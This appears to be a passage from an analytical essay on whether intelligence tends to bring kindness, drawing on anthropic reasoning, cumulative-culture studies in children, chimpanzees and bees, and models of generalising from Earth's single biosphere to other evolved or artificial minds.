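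The side branches of the evolutionary tree are less affected, because elephants, dolphins and crows didn't have to be kind for us to exist. Suppose each independent clever lineage has a 0.8 chance of being prosocial if the link is general, and a 0.4 chance if it is only local, since the local hypothesis still allows for some kind animals. These figures are invented, but they show how the evidence adds up over three lineages.

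| Prosocial lineages out of three | Probability if the link is general | Probability if the link is local | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.512 | 0.064 | 8 |
| 2 | 0.384 | 0.288 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.096 | 0.432 | 0.22 |
| 0 | 0.008 | 0.216 | 0.04 |

If all three lineages are prosocial, the likelihood ratio is 0.8³/0.4³ = 8 in favor of a general link, which makes that link 89% likely starting from even odds. If only two are, the ratio is (0.8² × 0.2)/(0.4² × 0.6) = 1.33, and the probability is 57%. A single exception removes most of the evidence because a lineage without prosocial drives is three times as probable if the link is local.

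SIA changes the first step of this argument. Suppose a million planets each have one species clever enough to do science, which it will do if it is also prosocial. A general link would produce investigators on 800,000 of them and a local link on 400,000. This difference doesn't matter under SSA if the reference class contains only investigators, because all of them will find that they are prosocial. SIA favours the general link by a factor of 800,000/400,000 = 2 before we look at any other animal. Three prosocial side branches would raise the ratio to 16, and two out of three would raise it to 2.67. Whitmire's approach would also give our own line a ratio of 2, since investigators were twice as likely to appear if the link is general.

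This factor of 2 assumes that intelligence is equally common on both hypotheses. But if the link is local, intelligence might be able to evolve without group life, and so might evolve five times as often. There would then be 2.5 times as many investigators if the link is local, and SIA would count against the coupling claim.

### What the side branches can still hide

The calculation above treats the side branches as independent, but they all evolved on one planet. Shulman and Bostrom warn that Earth's geology or place in the Solar System might be unusually favourable to intelligence. They also note that humans, crows and octopuses all inherited a nervous system from one worm-like ancestor. Some obscure feature of that ancestor may have been both extremely improbable and essential to every clever animal descended from it.

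The ancestor could have affected kindness in the same way. Suppose the link is only local, and that early nervous systems come in two equally common kinds. Clever lineages become prosocial 70% of the time with the first kind and 10% of the time with the second, so the average is still 40%. But if only prosocial species produce investigators, investigators are seven times as likely to live on a planet with the first kind. The probability that they see three prosocial side branches is then

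(7/8 × 0.7³) + (1/8 × 0.1³) ≈ 0.30,

compared with 0.064 before. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to 0.512/0.30, or about 1.7. Finding more lineages wouldn't help much either, because each further prosocial one would now multiply the ratio by only about 1.14 instead of 2. The selection effect has reached the side branches through the ancestor they share with us.

Researchers can also introduce bias when they decide which animals to call clever, because some treat kindness as a sign of intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that put elephants on a level with great apes partly because of their empathy, and Mills and colleagues include prosociality in a list of features that often characterise human-like intelligence. If an animal had to show empathy to count as clever, the ratio would be 1.

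Less obvious choices also affect the ratio. If we start with three prosocial lineages and add the octopus as a fourth that lacks prosocial drives, the ratio falls from 8 to 8 × (0.2/0.6), or about 2.7. It would be fairer to choose the animals by how well they do on tests of learning and problem solving, before checking how they treat one another.

### Who counts as an observer

Under SSA, the evidence from our own line has a likelihood ratio of 1 only if the reference class is limited to investigators. Out of every 100 clever species, 80 are prosocial if the link is general and 40 if it is local. If the reference class also includes clever species that never do science, finding that we belong to a prosocial species has a likelihood ratio of 80/40 = 2, the same as under SIA.

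That calculation counts each species once. If we count individuals instead, and prosocial species have a hundred times as many members as the others, a random observer almost certainly belongs to a prosocial species on either hypothesis. The proportion of observers in prosocial species is 8,000 out of 8,020 if the link is general and 4,000 out of 4,060 if it is local, so the ratio between the two proportions falls to about 1.01. In his slides, Shulman avoids counting individuals by treating the Earth as a random draw from all planets with civilisations, but he presents this as one choice among several.

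A very narrow reference class causes a different problem. In the coin-toss example, if the class contains only people who have already learned that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA leaves the odds even. Similarly, if our class contained only investigators who had found three prosocial side branches, that finding would be certain on both hypotheses, provided the universe was large enough to contain such investigators, so the side branches would not be evidence for either one. Defining the class this way would make almost any observation useless as evidence, which is a good reason not to make it so narrow.

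In *Anthropic principle in cosmology*, Carter would give equal weight to all observers sufficiently like us, including aliens of comparable intellect. This is a middle way between giving weight only to the position we actually occupy, which would teach us nothing about anywhere else, and treating our neighbourhood as typical of the whole universe. Carter doesn't say exactly who qualifies, and he wonders whether a great physicist should get more weight than a child who dies before learning to count. It is also unclear whether a brilliant alien that lives alone and never shares its discoveries should qualify.

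Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, proposes doing without a reference class. You ask how probable it is that someone with all your memories and observations would exist, rather than treating yourself as a random draw. The results often resemble SIA's, so human kindness would probably also be evidence for a general link under this approach.

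Bostrom's chapter *Observation Selection Theory Applied* suggests that, even with the dispute unsettled, such arguments are more scientifically rigorous the less they depend on exactly how we define the reference class. By this standard, the side branches are better evidence than our own kindness. Their ratio stays the same whether we count investigators or all clever species, as long as we don't define the class by what its members have found out about other animals. The ratio for our own line can be anywhere from 1 to 2, depending on choices that nobody knows how to make.

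## Cumulative culture as a filter on which minds get to ask

Science may depend on prosocial drives because it depends on cumulative culture, which is socially learned knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

The argument is that a species needs science to ask what minds in general are like, and needs cumulative culture to have science. Cumulative culture may in turn require prosocial drives, since knowledge is more likely to survive where experts tolerate learners, teach them and don't mislead them. A clever species without such drives might form opinions about other minds, but those opinions would be lost when the individuals who held them died. If so, most species that ask the question would be prosocial.

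### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 of the universe's 1,000 intelligent lineages are prosocial, and that cumulative culture takes off in 10% of those and 0.5% of the rest.

| | Lineages | Culture takes off in | Lineages that ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Not prosocial | 800 | 0.5% | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 24 |

Of the 24 lineages that ask, 20 are prosocial. That is 83%, compared with 20% of all intelligent lineages.

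The odds that a random lineage is prosocial are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Culture takes off 20 times as often in prosocial lineages, so the odds among lineages that ask are 0.25 × 20, or five to one. This result depends on the ratio between the two rates, so rates of one in a million for prosocial lineages and one in 20 million for the rest would give the same odds. If the ratio were 2, a third of the lineages that ask would be prosocial, and if it were 1, there would be no filter.

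A strong filter makes our kindness poor evidence about other minds. Suppose that in a kinder universe, 800 of the 1,000 lineages were prosocial. Then 80 prosocial lineages and one other would ask, so 99% of the askers would be prosocial. If we treat ourselves as a random draw from the species that ask, our kindness is only about 1.2 times as probable in that universe as in the first universe (0.99/0.83). Without a filter, it would be four times as probable (0.8/0.2). Someone who uses the Self-Indication Assumption would get a ratio of four with or without the filter, because the kinder universe has four times as many prosocial species asking.

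### Could one mind do science alone?

The step from science to cumulative culture seems the safest. Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* that nobody starting from scratch could split the atom in one lifetime, or even think of trying. *It's not who you know*, a study of how children copy and innovate, counts scientific methods and institutional norms among the things people have built up over centuries.

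How much a species needs culture depends on what its members can do alone. In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) call a group's knowledge cumulative if an average member would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average level by learning alone. In a group of ten, the chance that all ten would get there separately is below 0.001¹⁰, or 10⁻³⁰.

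A creature that lived for ten thousand years could discover much more on its own than we can, and might even do competent astronomy alone. Cumulative culture would therefore be a weaker filter for such a species than for a short-lived one like the octopus.

### The puzzle box

The best-known evidence that cumulative culture needs kindness comes from an experiment by Dean, Kendal and colleagues, reported in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012). They gave versions of the same puzzle box to 35 children aged three and four in Scottish nurseries, 74 chimpanzees in Texas and about 20 capuchin monkeys in France. Sliding a door revealed a reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it reach the best one. The animals could win carrot, then apple, then grapes, while the children could win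 increasingly attractive stickers. Each stage had two sets of controls, so two individuals could work side by side.

Only the children did well. After 30 hours, one of the 33 chimpanzees in the main experiment had reached the last stage and four others had reached the second. After 53 hours, two capuchins had reached the second stage and none had reached the last. Fifteen children reached the last stage, though they had only two and a half hours. Dean and colleagues also trained one female from each of four other chimpanzee groups to open the whole box, but this made little difference to how well her companions did.

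The children also gave one another 23 clear instructions, such as which button to push, and 215 of the stickers they had won. No chimpanzee or capuchin voluntarily gave away food, and chimpanzee mothers took food from their young more often than the young took it from them.

Children who received more help got further:

| Stage reached | Children | Another child taught them | Mostly copied what they had just seen | Another child gave them a sticker | None of these |
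|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| First | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Second | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 15 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 0 |

Dean and colleagues tested four other explanations for why animals fail to build on one another's discoveries. Thieves might discourage animals that solve the puzzle box, dominant animals might monopolise it, others might ignore low-ranking inventors, or animals might stop exploring once they have a solution that works. The data supported none of them. Individuals that lost more rewards to thieves did better, probably because better performers had more to steal.

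These results fit the filter argument well, but they don't show that kindness made the difference. The 15 most successful children came from only five groups, so one talkative child could have affected several results. Being given a sticker also doesn't obviously teach a child how to turn a dial. Dean and colleagues take the gifts as a sign that children saw the task as a shared one, and they think a third factor is unlikely to explain both the help and the success. But time spent near the box might be such a factor, since a child who stayed close would have had more chance to practise, hear advice and be given a sticker.

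The comparison between species is even weaker, because it has only three data points. The children could talk, and all 23 instructions were spoken, so language may have mattered more than generosity. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, the primatologist Victoria Horner replied that chimpanzees can imitate and behave prosocially, and may even teach. She thought that cumulative culture must be extremely rare in other species, but that the data did not show that chimpanzees lack it.

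It is also unclear whether teaching or cumulative culture came first. According to *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Dean and colleagues treat cumulative culture as a consequence of teaching, imitation and prosocial behaviour. If people instead became keen teachers because they already had a growing stock of knowledge worth teaching, cumulative culture could have started without much prosocial behaviour.

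### Learning by watching

Two studies from 2024 suggest that animals can learn things they would not have invented, even from a companion that isn't trying to help. Bridges and colleagues built a box in which a bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one to reach sugar water. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 or 72 hours, and no bee opened one. Even the bees trained as demonstrators would not push the blue tab until the researchers added a temporary reward under it.

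Fifteen untrained bees then foraged beside demonstrators for up to 13 hours, and five learned the whole sequence. The successful bees followed closely behind a demonstrator while it opened boxes for about 35 seconds per session, compared with 16 seconds for the others, although this difference just missed statistical significance. All five successful bees had watched demonstrators that squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the five bees paired with a demonstrator that made two separate pushes learned anything.

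van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, found something similar in 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a spring-loaded drawer and hold it open while putting the ball in. Nobody managed this in three months, with about 75 balls lying around. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups. Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the trick, and each had watched at least nine successes before managing one.

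The more successes a chimpanzee had watched, the faster it learned. On the lowest plausible estimate, each success watched added 0.461 times the learning rate of a chimpanzee that had watched none, so one that had watched ten would learn 1 + 10 × 0.461 = 5.6 times as fast. But one chimpanzee, Maggie, watched 289 successes and never learned.

Neither study found cumulative culture, which requires successive improvements. Most bumblebee colonies in temperate regions last less than a year, and the young queens that survive may have little chance to learn from experienced foragers. Van Leeuwen and colleagues can't say exactly what the chimpanzees copied. But both studies weaken the claim that only generous animals can learn what they couldn't invent, because the trained chimpanzees were working for peanuts and the bees for sugar. *Observational Conditioning in Flower Choice Copying by Bumblebees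 (Bombus terrestris)* describes bees using information about flowers that other foragers reveal inadvertently, which is closer to eavesdropping than to teaching.

The learners did need others to let them get close. In *Social tolerance and role model diversity increase tool use learning opportunities*, Nodé-Langlois, Rolland and colleagues (2025) report 2,343 occasions on which 35 young wild chimpanzees in the Taï forest in Ivory Coast watched another chimpanzee from close range. About 92% of these involved food. The young watched many individuals and preferred those that were older and more tolerant. Nodé-Langlois and colleagues conclude that a species may need a tolerant society to acquire and keep a varied set of tools. They also cite research that links prosocial behaviour to the use of composite tools in captive chimpanzees.

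That conclusion goes further than the observations, which show whom the young watch but not how much they would learn in a harsher society. Young chimpanzees also did not start handling tools any sooner after watching than after begging. Tolerance is also much weaker than a prosocial drive, since an individual can let others watch without caring about their welfare. In the comparison of six macaque species by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, stricter societies tended to be more tolerant when the animals fed together on a patch of peanuts, so learners may have plenty to watch even in a steep hierarchy.

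### Why animal cultures stop growing

Some animal traditions improve over time. Bridges and colleagues describe an experiment in which pairs of homing pigeons found better routes when researchers kept replacing one member. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* reports the primatologist Christophe Boesch's argument that wild chimpanzees' more elaborate techniques for cracking nuts and extracting honey built up in stages. This history is inferred, because nobody observed those stages. *Cultural evolution of systematically structured behaviour in a non-human primate* raises the possibility that accumulation results simply from behaviour passing from one individual to the next, whatever special abilities they have.

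Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think researchers have been looking for the wrong difference between human and animal culture. They compared human culture with animal culture and with other ways parents influence their offspring, including chemical changes that affect how genes work, and concluded that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to humans. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years the fungus passed down this way has become genetically different from its wild relatives.

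Morgan and Feldman think that human culture is special because it can keep developing indefinitely. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan illustrates this with making breakfast for his sons. He fetches the bowls and pots, measures the ingredients, cooks them and serves them, and each of these goals has its own smaller steps. He suggests that other animals may have trouble imagining long sequences or goals within goals, which would limit how elaborate their traditions can become.

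If this is right, the filter may select species for a kind of intelligence rather than for kindness. Tolerance and teaching are part of the argument mainly because they help learners copy accurately, and Morgan and Feldman think animals lack something other than accurate copying. Tolerance and teaching may still matter for long procedures, which are harder to learn by watching. The bees could not learn even a two-step task when the demonstrator left a gap between the steps.

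Reluctance to change may also hold animals back. *Foundations of cumulative culture in apes* describes chimpanzees that had learned a laborious way to get a food token out of a box and then saw a companion use a quicker one. Only a small minority switched, until the researchers made the old method much less efficient. Dean and colleagues found no such reluctance, but their chimpanzees had spent less time practising an inferior method. *Chimpanzees' behavioral flexibility, social tolerance, and use of tool-composites* points out that cumulative culture needs animals that will modify what they already know as well as invent new things, which even a perfectly selfish animal could do.

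### A model of the take-off

Muthukrishna and colleagues used a simulation to ask when culture takes off. It begins with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations. Each individual has a brain of size b, which it can fill with useful knowledge, a, by learning alone or from others. Its chance of dying before it can reproduce is

(b²/10,000) × e^(−λa/b),

where λ measures how much knowledge improves survival. With a brain of size 50 and a λ of 1, an individual that knows nothing has a 25% chance of dying, while one whose brain is full has a 9% chance. A big brain is therefore a burden unless there is something to put in it.

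In most runs, the simulated species went on learning mainly by themselves. Cumulative culture took off only in a narrow range of conditions:

- Learners had to copy very accurately. When the simulation began with animals that learned alone, they had to acquire nearly 100% of what the individual they copied knew. When it began with animals that already learned from others, about 85% was enough.
- Reproduction had to be fairly equal, though not perfectly so. If a few knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, populations tended to fill up with big-brained animals that learned alone, and they often died out.
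- The ancestors had to be good at inventing things, so that there was something worth copying.
- The environment had to reward knowledge well enough to pay for a large brain.

Small improvements in how accurately knowledge is passed on can greatly increase how much accumulates. If each generation passes on a fraction f of its knowledge and adds one new unit, knowledge stops growing at 1/(1 − f) units, where the losses equal the gain. That limit is 4 units if f is 75%, 20 if it is 95% and 100 if it is 99%.

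There is some support for the filter argument. Muthukrishna and colleagues associate more equal reproduction with mostly monogamous societies, shared care of young and norms of sharing. They also say that teaching and tolerance help make copying accurate. *The origins of human cumulative culture* gives a compatible account of hunter-gatherers, in which equality, cooperation with non-relatives and frequent moves between camps allowed teaching and accurate copying to evolve.

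But the model doesn't represent motives. It uses a single number, the accuracy of copying, to cover teaching and tolerance as well as the ability to imitate and to read minds, so a species of excellent observers could have the same accuracy as a species of devoted teachers. The useful knowledge could also be about how to deceive or coerce others, and Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that rivalry may have made our ancestors better at reading minds, which later made them better at learning. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, which describes another model of how brains and culture grow together, likewise says that almost any skill can drive this growth if it is demanding, useful and hard to learn without accurate copying, and that this is compatible with the Machiavellian account of intelligence.

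### Powell on culture as an accident

In *Contingency and Convergence* (2020), Powell describes cumulative culture as the major exception to the rule that minds evolve repeatedly, and argues that the abilities behind it came together by accident and are probably very rare.

In her interview with Carroll, she based this partly on how late human culture became strongly cumulative. She said humans had already had language, morality and close cooperation for perhaps hundreds of thousands of years. For 99% of our history, she said, we affected the environment about as much as other social carnivores did, and for tens of thousands of years there were only about 20,000 of us. She doubts that humans are smarter than dolphins, and attributes the apparent difference to culture. She also thinks one could list 30 or 40 separate adaptations that culture needed, including hands free for delicate work,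 which we had because our ancestors began walking upright for some other reason.

If Powell is right, kindness was not enough to start cumulative culture, since our ancestors were kind long before it began. The filter argument could still hold, because kindness could still be necessary, but both rates in the worked example would be far lower. However, if culture took off only once on Earth, we can't tell whether it needed kindness, just as we can't tell whether it needed hands.

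One reviewer of the book objects that Powell ignores contrary evidence and other reasonable interpretations of the history of life, and that her account at best describes how things could have happened. The reviewer also thinks that, after insisting on how much we have in common with other animals, Powell puts humans back at the top of evolution by making human culture the rare achievement.

The filter argument requires only that a species accumulate a great deal of knowledge before it can investigate minds in general. Human culture need not be superior for the argument to hold, so the complaint about rank matters little here. The first complaint is more important, because it leaves open how rarely cultures accumulate that much knowledge and what this depends on.

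### Culture without kindness

One way knowledge can spread without goodwill is through prestige. *Cumulative Culture*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, notes that people tend to copy whoever seems most successful, which helps to preserve improvements. The successful person doesn't have to like being copied. A scientist who publishes only to become famous still shares results that readers can check without trusting the scientist's motives.

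Coercion can also transmit skills. A sergeant can teach recruits to strip a rifle without caring about any of them. Muthukrishna and colleagues mention compulsory schooling as one way societies make copying more accurate. Many teachers are kind, but the law requires attendance whether they are or not. An intelligent species that taught its young through fear might accumulate knowledge more slowly than we did, but it could have a very long time to do it.

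Even animals without much of a mind can teach. Powell pointed out to Carroll that ants teach, though their methods are very different from ours. In the best-known case, an ant that has found food leads a nestmate to it and waits whenever the follower falls behind. Nobody knows whether the ant feels anything for its pupil, so teaching needn't be a sign of affection.

These objections don't remove the filter entirely, because selfish experts have reasons to hide what they know. This happened on a small scale among Japanese macaques that washed sweet potatoes in the sea. According to Bridges and colleagues, some macaques later began stealing washed potatoes, and others dug pools where thieves wouldn't see them. A young macaque can't learn from an adult that stays out of sight. So culture probably does start to accumulate more often in species whose members are reasonably generous, but a ratio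 as high as 20 to 1 is hard to defend on this evidence.

The filter also has little to do with how a species treats outsiders, because a species that passes knowledge among its own members might still be as hostile to everyone else as the parochial altruists in Choi and Bowles's model. For example, in 1660 scholars in London founded what became the Royal Society, and Charles II chartered a company that went on to ship enslaved Africans across the Atlantic.

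Powell, who has also written a book on moral progress with the philosopher Allen Buchanan, is more hopeful about where culture can lead. She told Carroll that people can notice that their norms are inconsistent and improve them, as they did when they abolished slavery. But she thinks this depends on surplus and education, and that people quickly turn against outsiders when they believe resources are scarce, whether or not they are. On this view, a culture may develop concern for outsiders after it has taken off, and may later lose it.

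### Species that never ask

Even if the filter were very strong, we could not use it to infer the drives of clever species without cumulative culture. In the worked example, 976 of the 1,000 lineages never ask anything, and 796 of those, or 82%, are not prosocial. Someone who met only the 24 that ask would get the wrong impression of the rest. If astronomers could detect signals only from species with cumulative culture, the senders would have passed through the same filter as we did, so even a hundred friendly messages would not correct the mistake.

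Species on the side branches of Earth's evolutionary tree escape this filter too. Dolphins would be especially useful evidence if Powell is right that they are about as clever as we are, since they have never built up a science.

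## Which wider population Earth's minds could represent

Dolphins may be better evidence about other minds than humans are, but it isn't obvious which other minds. Dolphins belong to several wider populations, and may represent one of them well and another hardly at all.

### The reference class problem

Say you want to know how likely your builder is to finish your kitchen on time. Your builder finishes 70% of jobs on time, but builders in your town finish only 40% of kitchens on time, and only 15% of jobs in houses as old as yours. All three figures are correct and apply to your job. You could look for a narrower group, such as your builder's kitchens in old houses, but there may be only two of those. If you describe the job in full detail, the group contains only your kitchen, which isn't finished yet, so you have no past results to use.

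Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and they usually treat it as a problem for people who define probability as frequency. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that most other useful accounts of probability have it as well. He proposes treating every probability as conditional. The kitchen then has one probability of being ready given this builder and another given this sort of house, but no single true probability. He concedes that you still have to decide which to rely on. The dispute over who counts as an observer is the same problem applied to ourselves.

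Earth's minds could represent at least three wider populations. The first is Earth's clever lineages. The animals that biologists have studied are a fair sample of these, although extinct and solitary species are badly under-represented. The sample also includes several independent cases, even after allowing for the resemblance between relatives.

Earth's animals amount to a single draw from the population of minds that evolve anywhere, because they share a planet and an origin of life. They are not a random sample at all of minds made by other processes, such as engineering. A finding about elephants could therefore be good evidence for a claim about animal minds on Earth, weak evidence for a claim about all evolved minds, and almost no evidence for a claim about all minds.

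### The space of possible minds

The widest population is every mind that could exist. The philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman proposed studying it in a 1984 paper, "The structure of the space of possible minds". Shanahan (2018), in *The Space of Possible Minds*, uses the phrase to cover animals, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every kind of AI that people might build.

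Ball (2022) quotes Sloman's paper at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman wanted researchers to list what different systems can do, from thermostats and amoebae upwards, and then explain what enables each system to do it, instead of looking for one boundary between things with minds and things without. He expected many sharp breaks and "not two but many extremes", rather than a smooth scale from simple to clever.

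If Sloman was right about the breaks, a trend in one part of the space of possible minds may stop at a break. Even if helpfulness rose with intelligence among mammals, we could not infer anything from that about a mind on the other side. Ball thinks the mapping of this space has barely begun, so nobody can say where the breaks are or whether all the animals we know are on the same side of them.

In the blog post *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) drew a rough map that shows all humans as a tiny dot inside much larger regions of possible minds. He thinks "AI" is about as informative a category as "everything that isn't a duck", and that two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia, whose cells at least use nearly the same molecular machine, ATP synthase.

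A commenter objected that sharing a component shows very little about how similar two things are. Every English document contains the word "the", but this doesn't make *Hamlet* more like an English restaurant menu than like a foreign play. The objection seems right. The commenter still agreed with Yudkowsky that the space of possible minds is very large.

Yudkowsky also argues from the number of possible minds. There could be about two to the power of a trillion minds specifiable in a trillion bits or fewer, so a claim about all minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one mind has some property has as many chances to be true. He therefore advises against saying that all minds do something or that no minds do.

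But the number of possible minds can't by itself refute the claim that intelligence entails kindness. Infinitely many whole numbers end in 0, and all of them are divisible by 5. People who make this claim believe the connection between intelligence and kindness is just as necessary. Yudkowsky limits his point to logically consistent properties, so it works only if a mind can consistently be both brilliant and callous. Armstrong's defence of the orthogonality thesis addresses that question directly and is the better argument.

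### What "most possible minds" could mean

The all-minds claim is about a tendency, so it needs a population of minds and a way of counting them. LessWrong's *Mind design space* points out that we can predict a good deal about a random human, such as having emotions and speaking a language, but can't expect the same of a random alien or AI. We can choose a random human by giving each of about eight billion people the same chance, but it is much less clear how to choose a random AI.

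*The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a computer program and every program as a whole number. The number of possible minds is infinite, because if a mind has a favourite number, you can make a different mind by replacing that number with the next one, and repeat this without end. No method can therefore give every possible mind the same chance of being picked. The chances must add up to 1, but they would add up to 0 if each were zero, and to more than 1 if each were the same number above zero.

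If you instead work through a list of all the minds to see what proportion are kind, the answer depends on the order of the list. Yampolskiy's trick turns one kind mind into infinitely many kind minds, and does the same for callous minds. A list that cycles through nine new callous minds and then one new kind mind will eventually reach every mind of both types, and 10% of its entries will be kind. If each cycle has nine kind minds and one callous mind, the list contains exactly the same minds, but 90% of its entries are kind.

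Yudkowsky's limit of a trillion bits makes the number of possible programs finite, so every program can have an equal chance of being drawn. But each extra bit doubles the number of programs, so over 99.9% of them are within ten bits of the maximum length. It is hard to see why the minds that come into existence should resemble a sample made up mostly of the longest programs allowed.

Another option is to favour simple minds by halving a program's weight for each extra bit. The result then depends on whether kindness makes a mind's program longer or shorter. If concern for others takes 20 extra bits, a callous mind gets about a million times (2²⁰) the weight of an otherwise similar kind one. If Sutskever is right that empathy comes from reusing one circuit, concern might save 20 bits, and kind minds would get the greater weight. Yampolskiy suggests measuring a mind's complexity by its shortest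 possible description, but notes that there is no general method for calculating this.

*Artificial Fun* (2016) argues that most possible minds are more intelligent than ours because humans can carry out only a limited number of the possible cognitive algorithms. But Yampolskiy also describes making new minds by adding a delay after every step of a program, one nanosecond for the first mind, two for the next and so on. This produces infinitely many minds slower than any human, so the conclusion doesn't follow without a rule for weighting minds.

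The claim that minds in general tend to be kind is not definite without a way to weight the minds. The same is true of the claim that most possible minds would be indifferent to us. The orthogonality thesis is unaffected because it concerns only what is possible.

The best solution is probably to ask about the minds that a particular process produces. Evolution on other planets or a company that trains AI systems would produce some minds more often than others, and these frequencies are real even if nobody knows them. Powell and Mariscal read Gould's thesis as a claim about frequencies of this kind. The all-minds claim then becomes a separate claim about each process, and could be true of some and false of others.

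### A model with two levels

The evolved-minds claim does have a definite population, so we can calculate how much one biosphere tells us about it. Let the strength of the link be the number of points by which prosocial drive rises, on some scale, for each extra point of intelligence. Each biosphere has its own strength, and these vary around a general average with a standard deviation of 0.5. Biologists measure Earth's strength with a standard error of 0.1. What they find is

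measured strength = general average + Earth's departure from the average + measurement error.

Earth's departure and the measurement error are independent, so their variances add. As an estimate of the general average, the measurement has an error of

√(0.1² + 0.5²) = √0.26 ≈ 0.51.

If the measured strength is 0.6, the 95% range for Earth runs from about 0.4 to 0.8, so the link clearly exists on Earth. The range for the general average runs from −0.4 to 1.6, so there may be no link, or clever species may be less kind. A prediction for the next biosphere is even more uncertain, because that biosphere will also differ from the average. The error becomes √(0.1² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71, and the range runs from −0.8 to 2.0.

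Better measurements on Earth would barely reduce the error on the general average. If biologists measured Earth's link ten times as precisely, that error would be √(0.01² + 0.5²), which is still 0.50. Measuring a second biosphere would help much more, even with a measurement error of 0.5, five times the original error for Earth. The two biospheres together would bring the error on the general average down to 0.41.

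The standard deviation of 0.5 is invented, and no amount of data from Earth can replace it with a real figure. The usual estimate of a variance divides by one less than the number of observations, and Earth is a single observation, so the divisor is zero. Measuring more of Earth's lineages would show how much the link varies between lineages, which is a different quantity.

Differences among Earth's lineages might still be a clue to differences between biospheres. If the link were strong in mammals and absent in birds, it would be surprising if whole biospheres differed less than that. Similarity among Earth's lineages would be much weaker evidence that biospheres are alike, because it sets no upper limit on how much biospheres differ. Powell and Mariscal describe how evolution could be predictable within each large group of animals but unpredictable from one group to another. Earth's lineages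 might likewise be similar only because they share an ancestor.

For minds that did not evolve, the model needs one more term, the difference between the average for evolved minds and the average for minds made in some other way. Observing even a thousand biospheres would give us a very precise average for evolved minds but would not measure this difference, so we would still need some other reason to apply that average to a machine.

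### What a single draw is worth

Even with an error as large as 0.51, the measurement from Earth is better than no observations. Suppose your best guess for the general average, before looking at any animals, was 0, with a standard deviation of 1. After the measurement of 0.6 on Earth, your best guess should be 0.6/(1 + 0.51²), or about 0.48, and the probability that the average is positive rises from 50% to 85%.

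The first biosphere observed is the most informative. It reduces the standard deviation of the estimate from 1 to 0.45, and a second, measured equally well, would reduce it only to 0.34. Ignoring the single case available would therefore be a mistake for anyone who had to bet on what other evolved minds are like.

How far the bet should move depends on how much biospheres vary. The table repeats the calculation for different standard deviations between biospheres, keeping the starting opinion and the measurement the same.

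| Standard deviation between biospheres | Best guess for the general average | Probability that the average is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.59 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 85% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 55% |

Two people can therefore agree about every animal on Earth and still disagree about aliens, if one thinks biospheres are much alike and the other thinks they vary enormously. We can't settle this by observation until someone finds a second biosphere. Theory might narrow the disagreement, though, if there are good reasons why the link couldn't vary much. Physicists have never measured gravity in most galaxies, for example, but they are confident about it because their well-tested theory doesn't depend on location.

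### Generalising from one example of life

Biologists have the same difficulty with life, and call it the N = 1 problem. In a chapter of Dick's *The Impact of Discovering Life Beyond Earth* (2015), the philosopher Carlos Mariscal explains that this problem is fairly recent. For nearly two thousand years, naturalists believed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter. If they had been right, each new appearance of life would have been a separate test of any general rule about life. Louis Pasteur's work discredited this belief, and Darwin's theory implied that living things are related, so all known life came to count as a single example.

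Mariscal thinks this is a reason for caution but not for giving up. He looks at why a generalisation holds, and compares two that are roughly true of all life on Earth. One is that organisms use the same genetic code, in which 64 three-letter sequences specify 20 amino acids. The other is that hereditary information is digital, meaning it consists of separate symbols, like letters in a text.

Francis Crick, who co-discovered DNA's structure, attributed the shared genetic code to common ancestry. Once many proteins depended on the code, almost any change to it would have been harmful because it would have altered many of them at once. Our code limits the damage from errors better than most alternatives, but thousands of other possible codes are just as good. Life that began separately could easily have ended up with one of those.

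Mariscal has a different reason to expect life everywhere to use some sort of digital code for heredity. If you photocopy a poem, then keep photocopying the latest copy, specks build up until nobody can read it. A text that you copy letter by letter can survive far more rounds, and this would be true on any planet.

He divides the possible reasons for a biological claim into six kinds: logic and mathematics, laws of physics and chemistry, principles of evolution, the starting conditions of a planet or universe, later historical accidents, and other conditions that happen to hold at the time. A claim applies only as widely as the least general reason it depends on. For example, "robins' eggs are blue" depends on history, but "eggs are roundish" may not.

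The same sorting applies to the reasons for expecting intelligence and prosocial drives to go together. The case for cooperation in repeated games is mathematical, the most general kind of reason, but it supports only cooperative behaviour, not a prosocial drive. Natural selection for helping relatives is an evolutionary principle, so it should operate on any planet where organisms reproduce and pass on their traits. It may well produce real concern for offspring, but it gives no reason for that concern to grow with intelligence.

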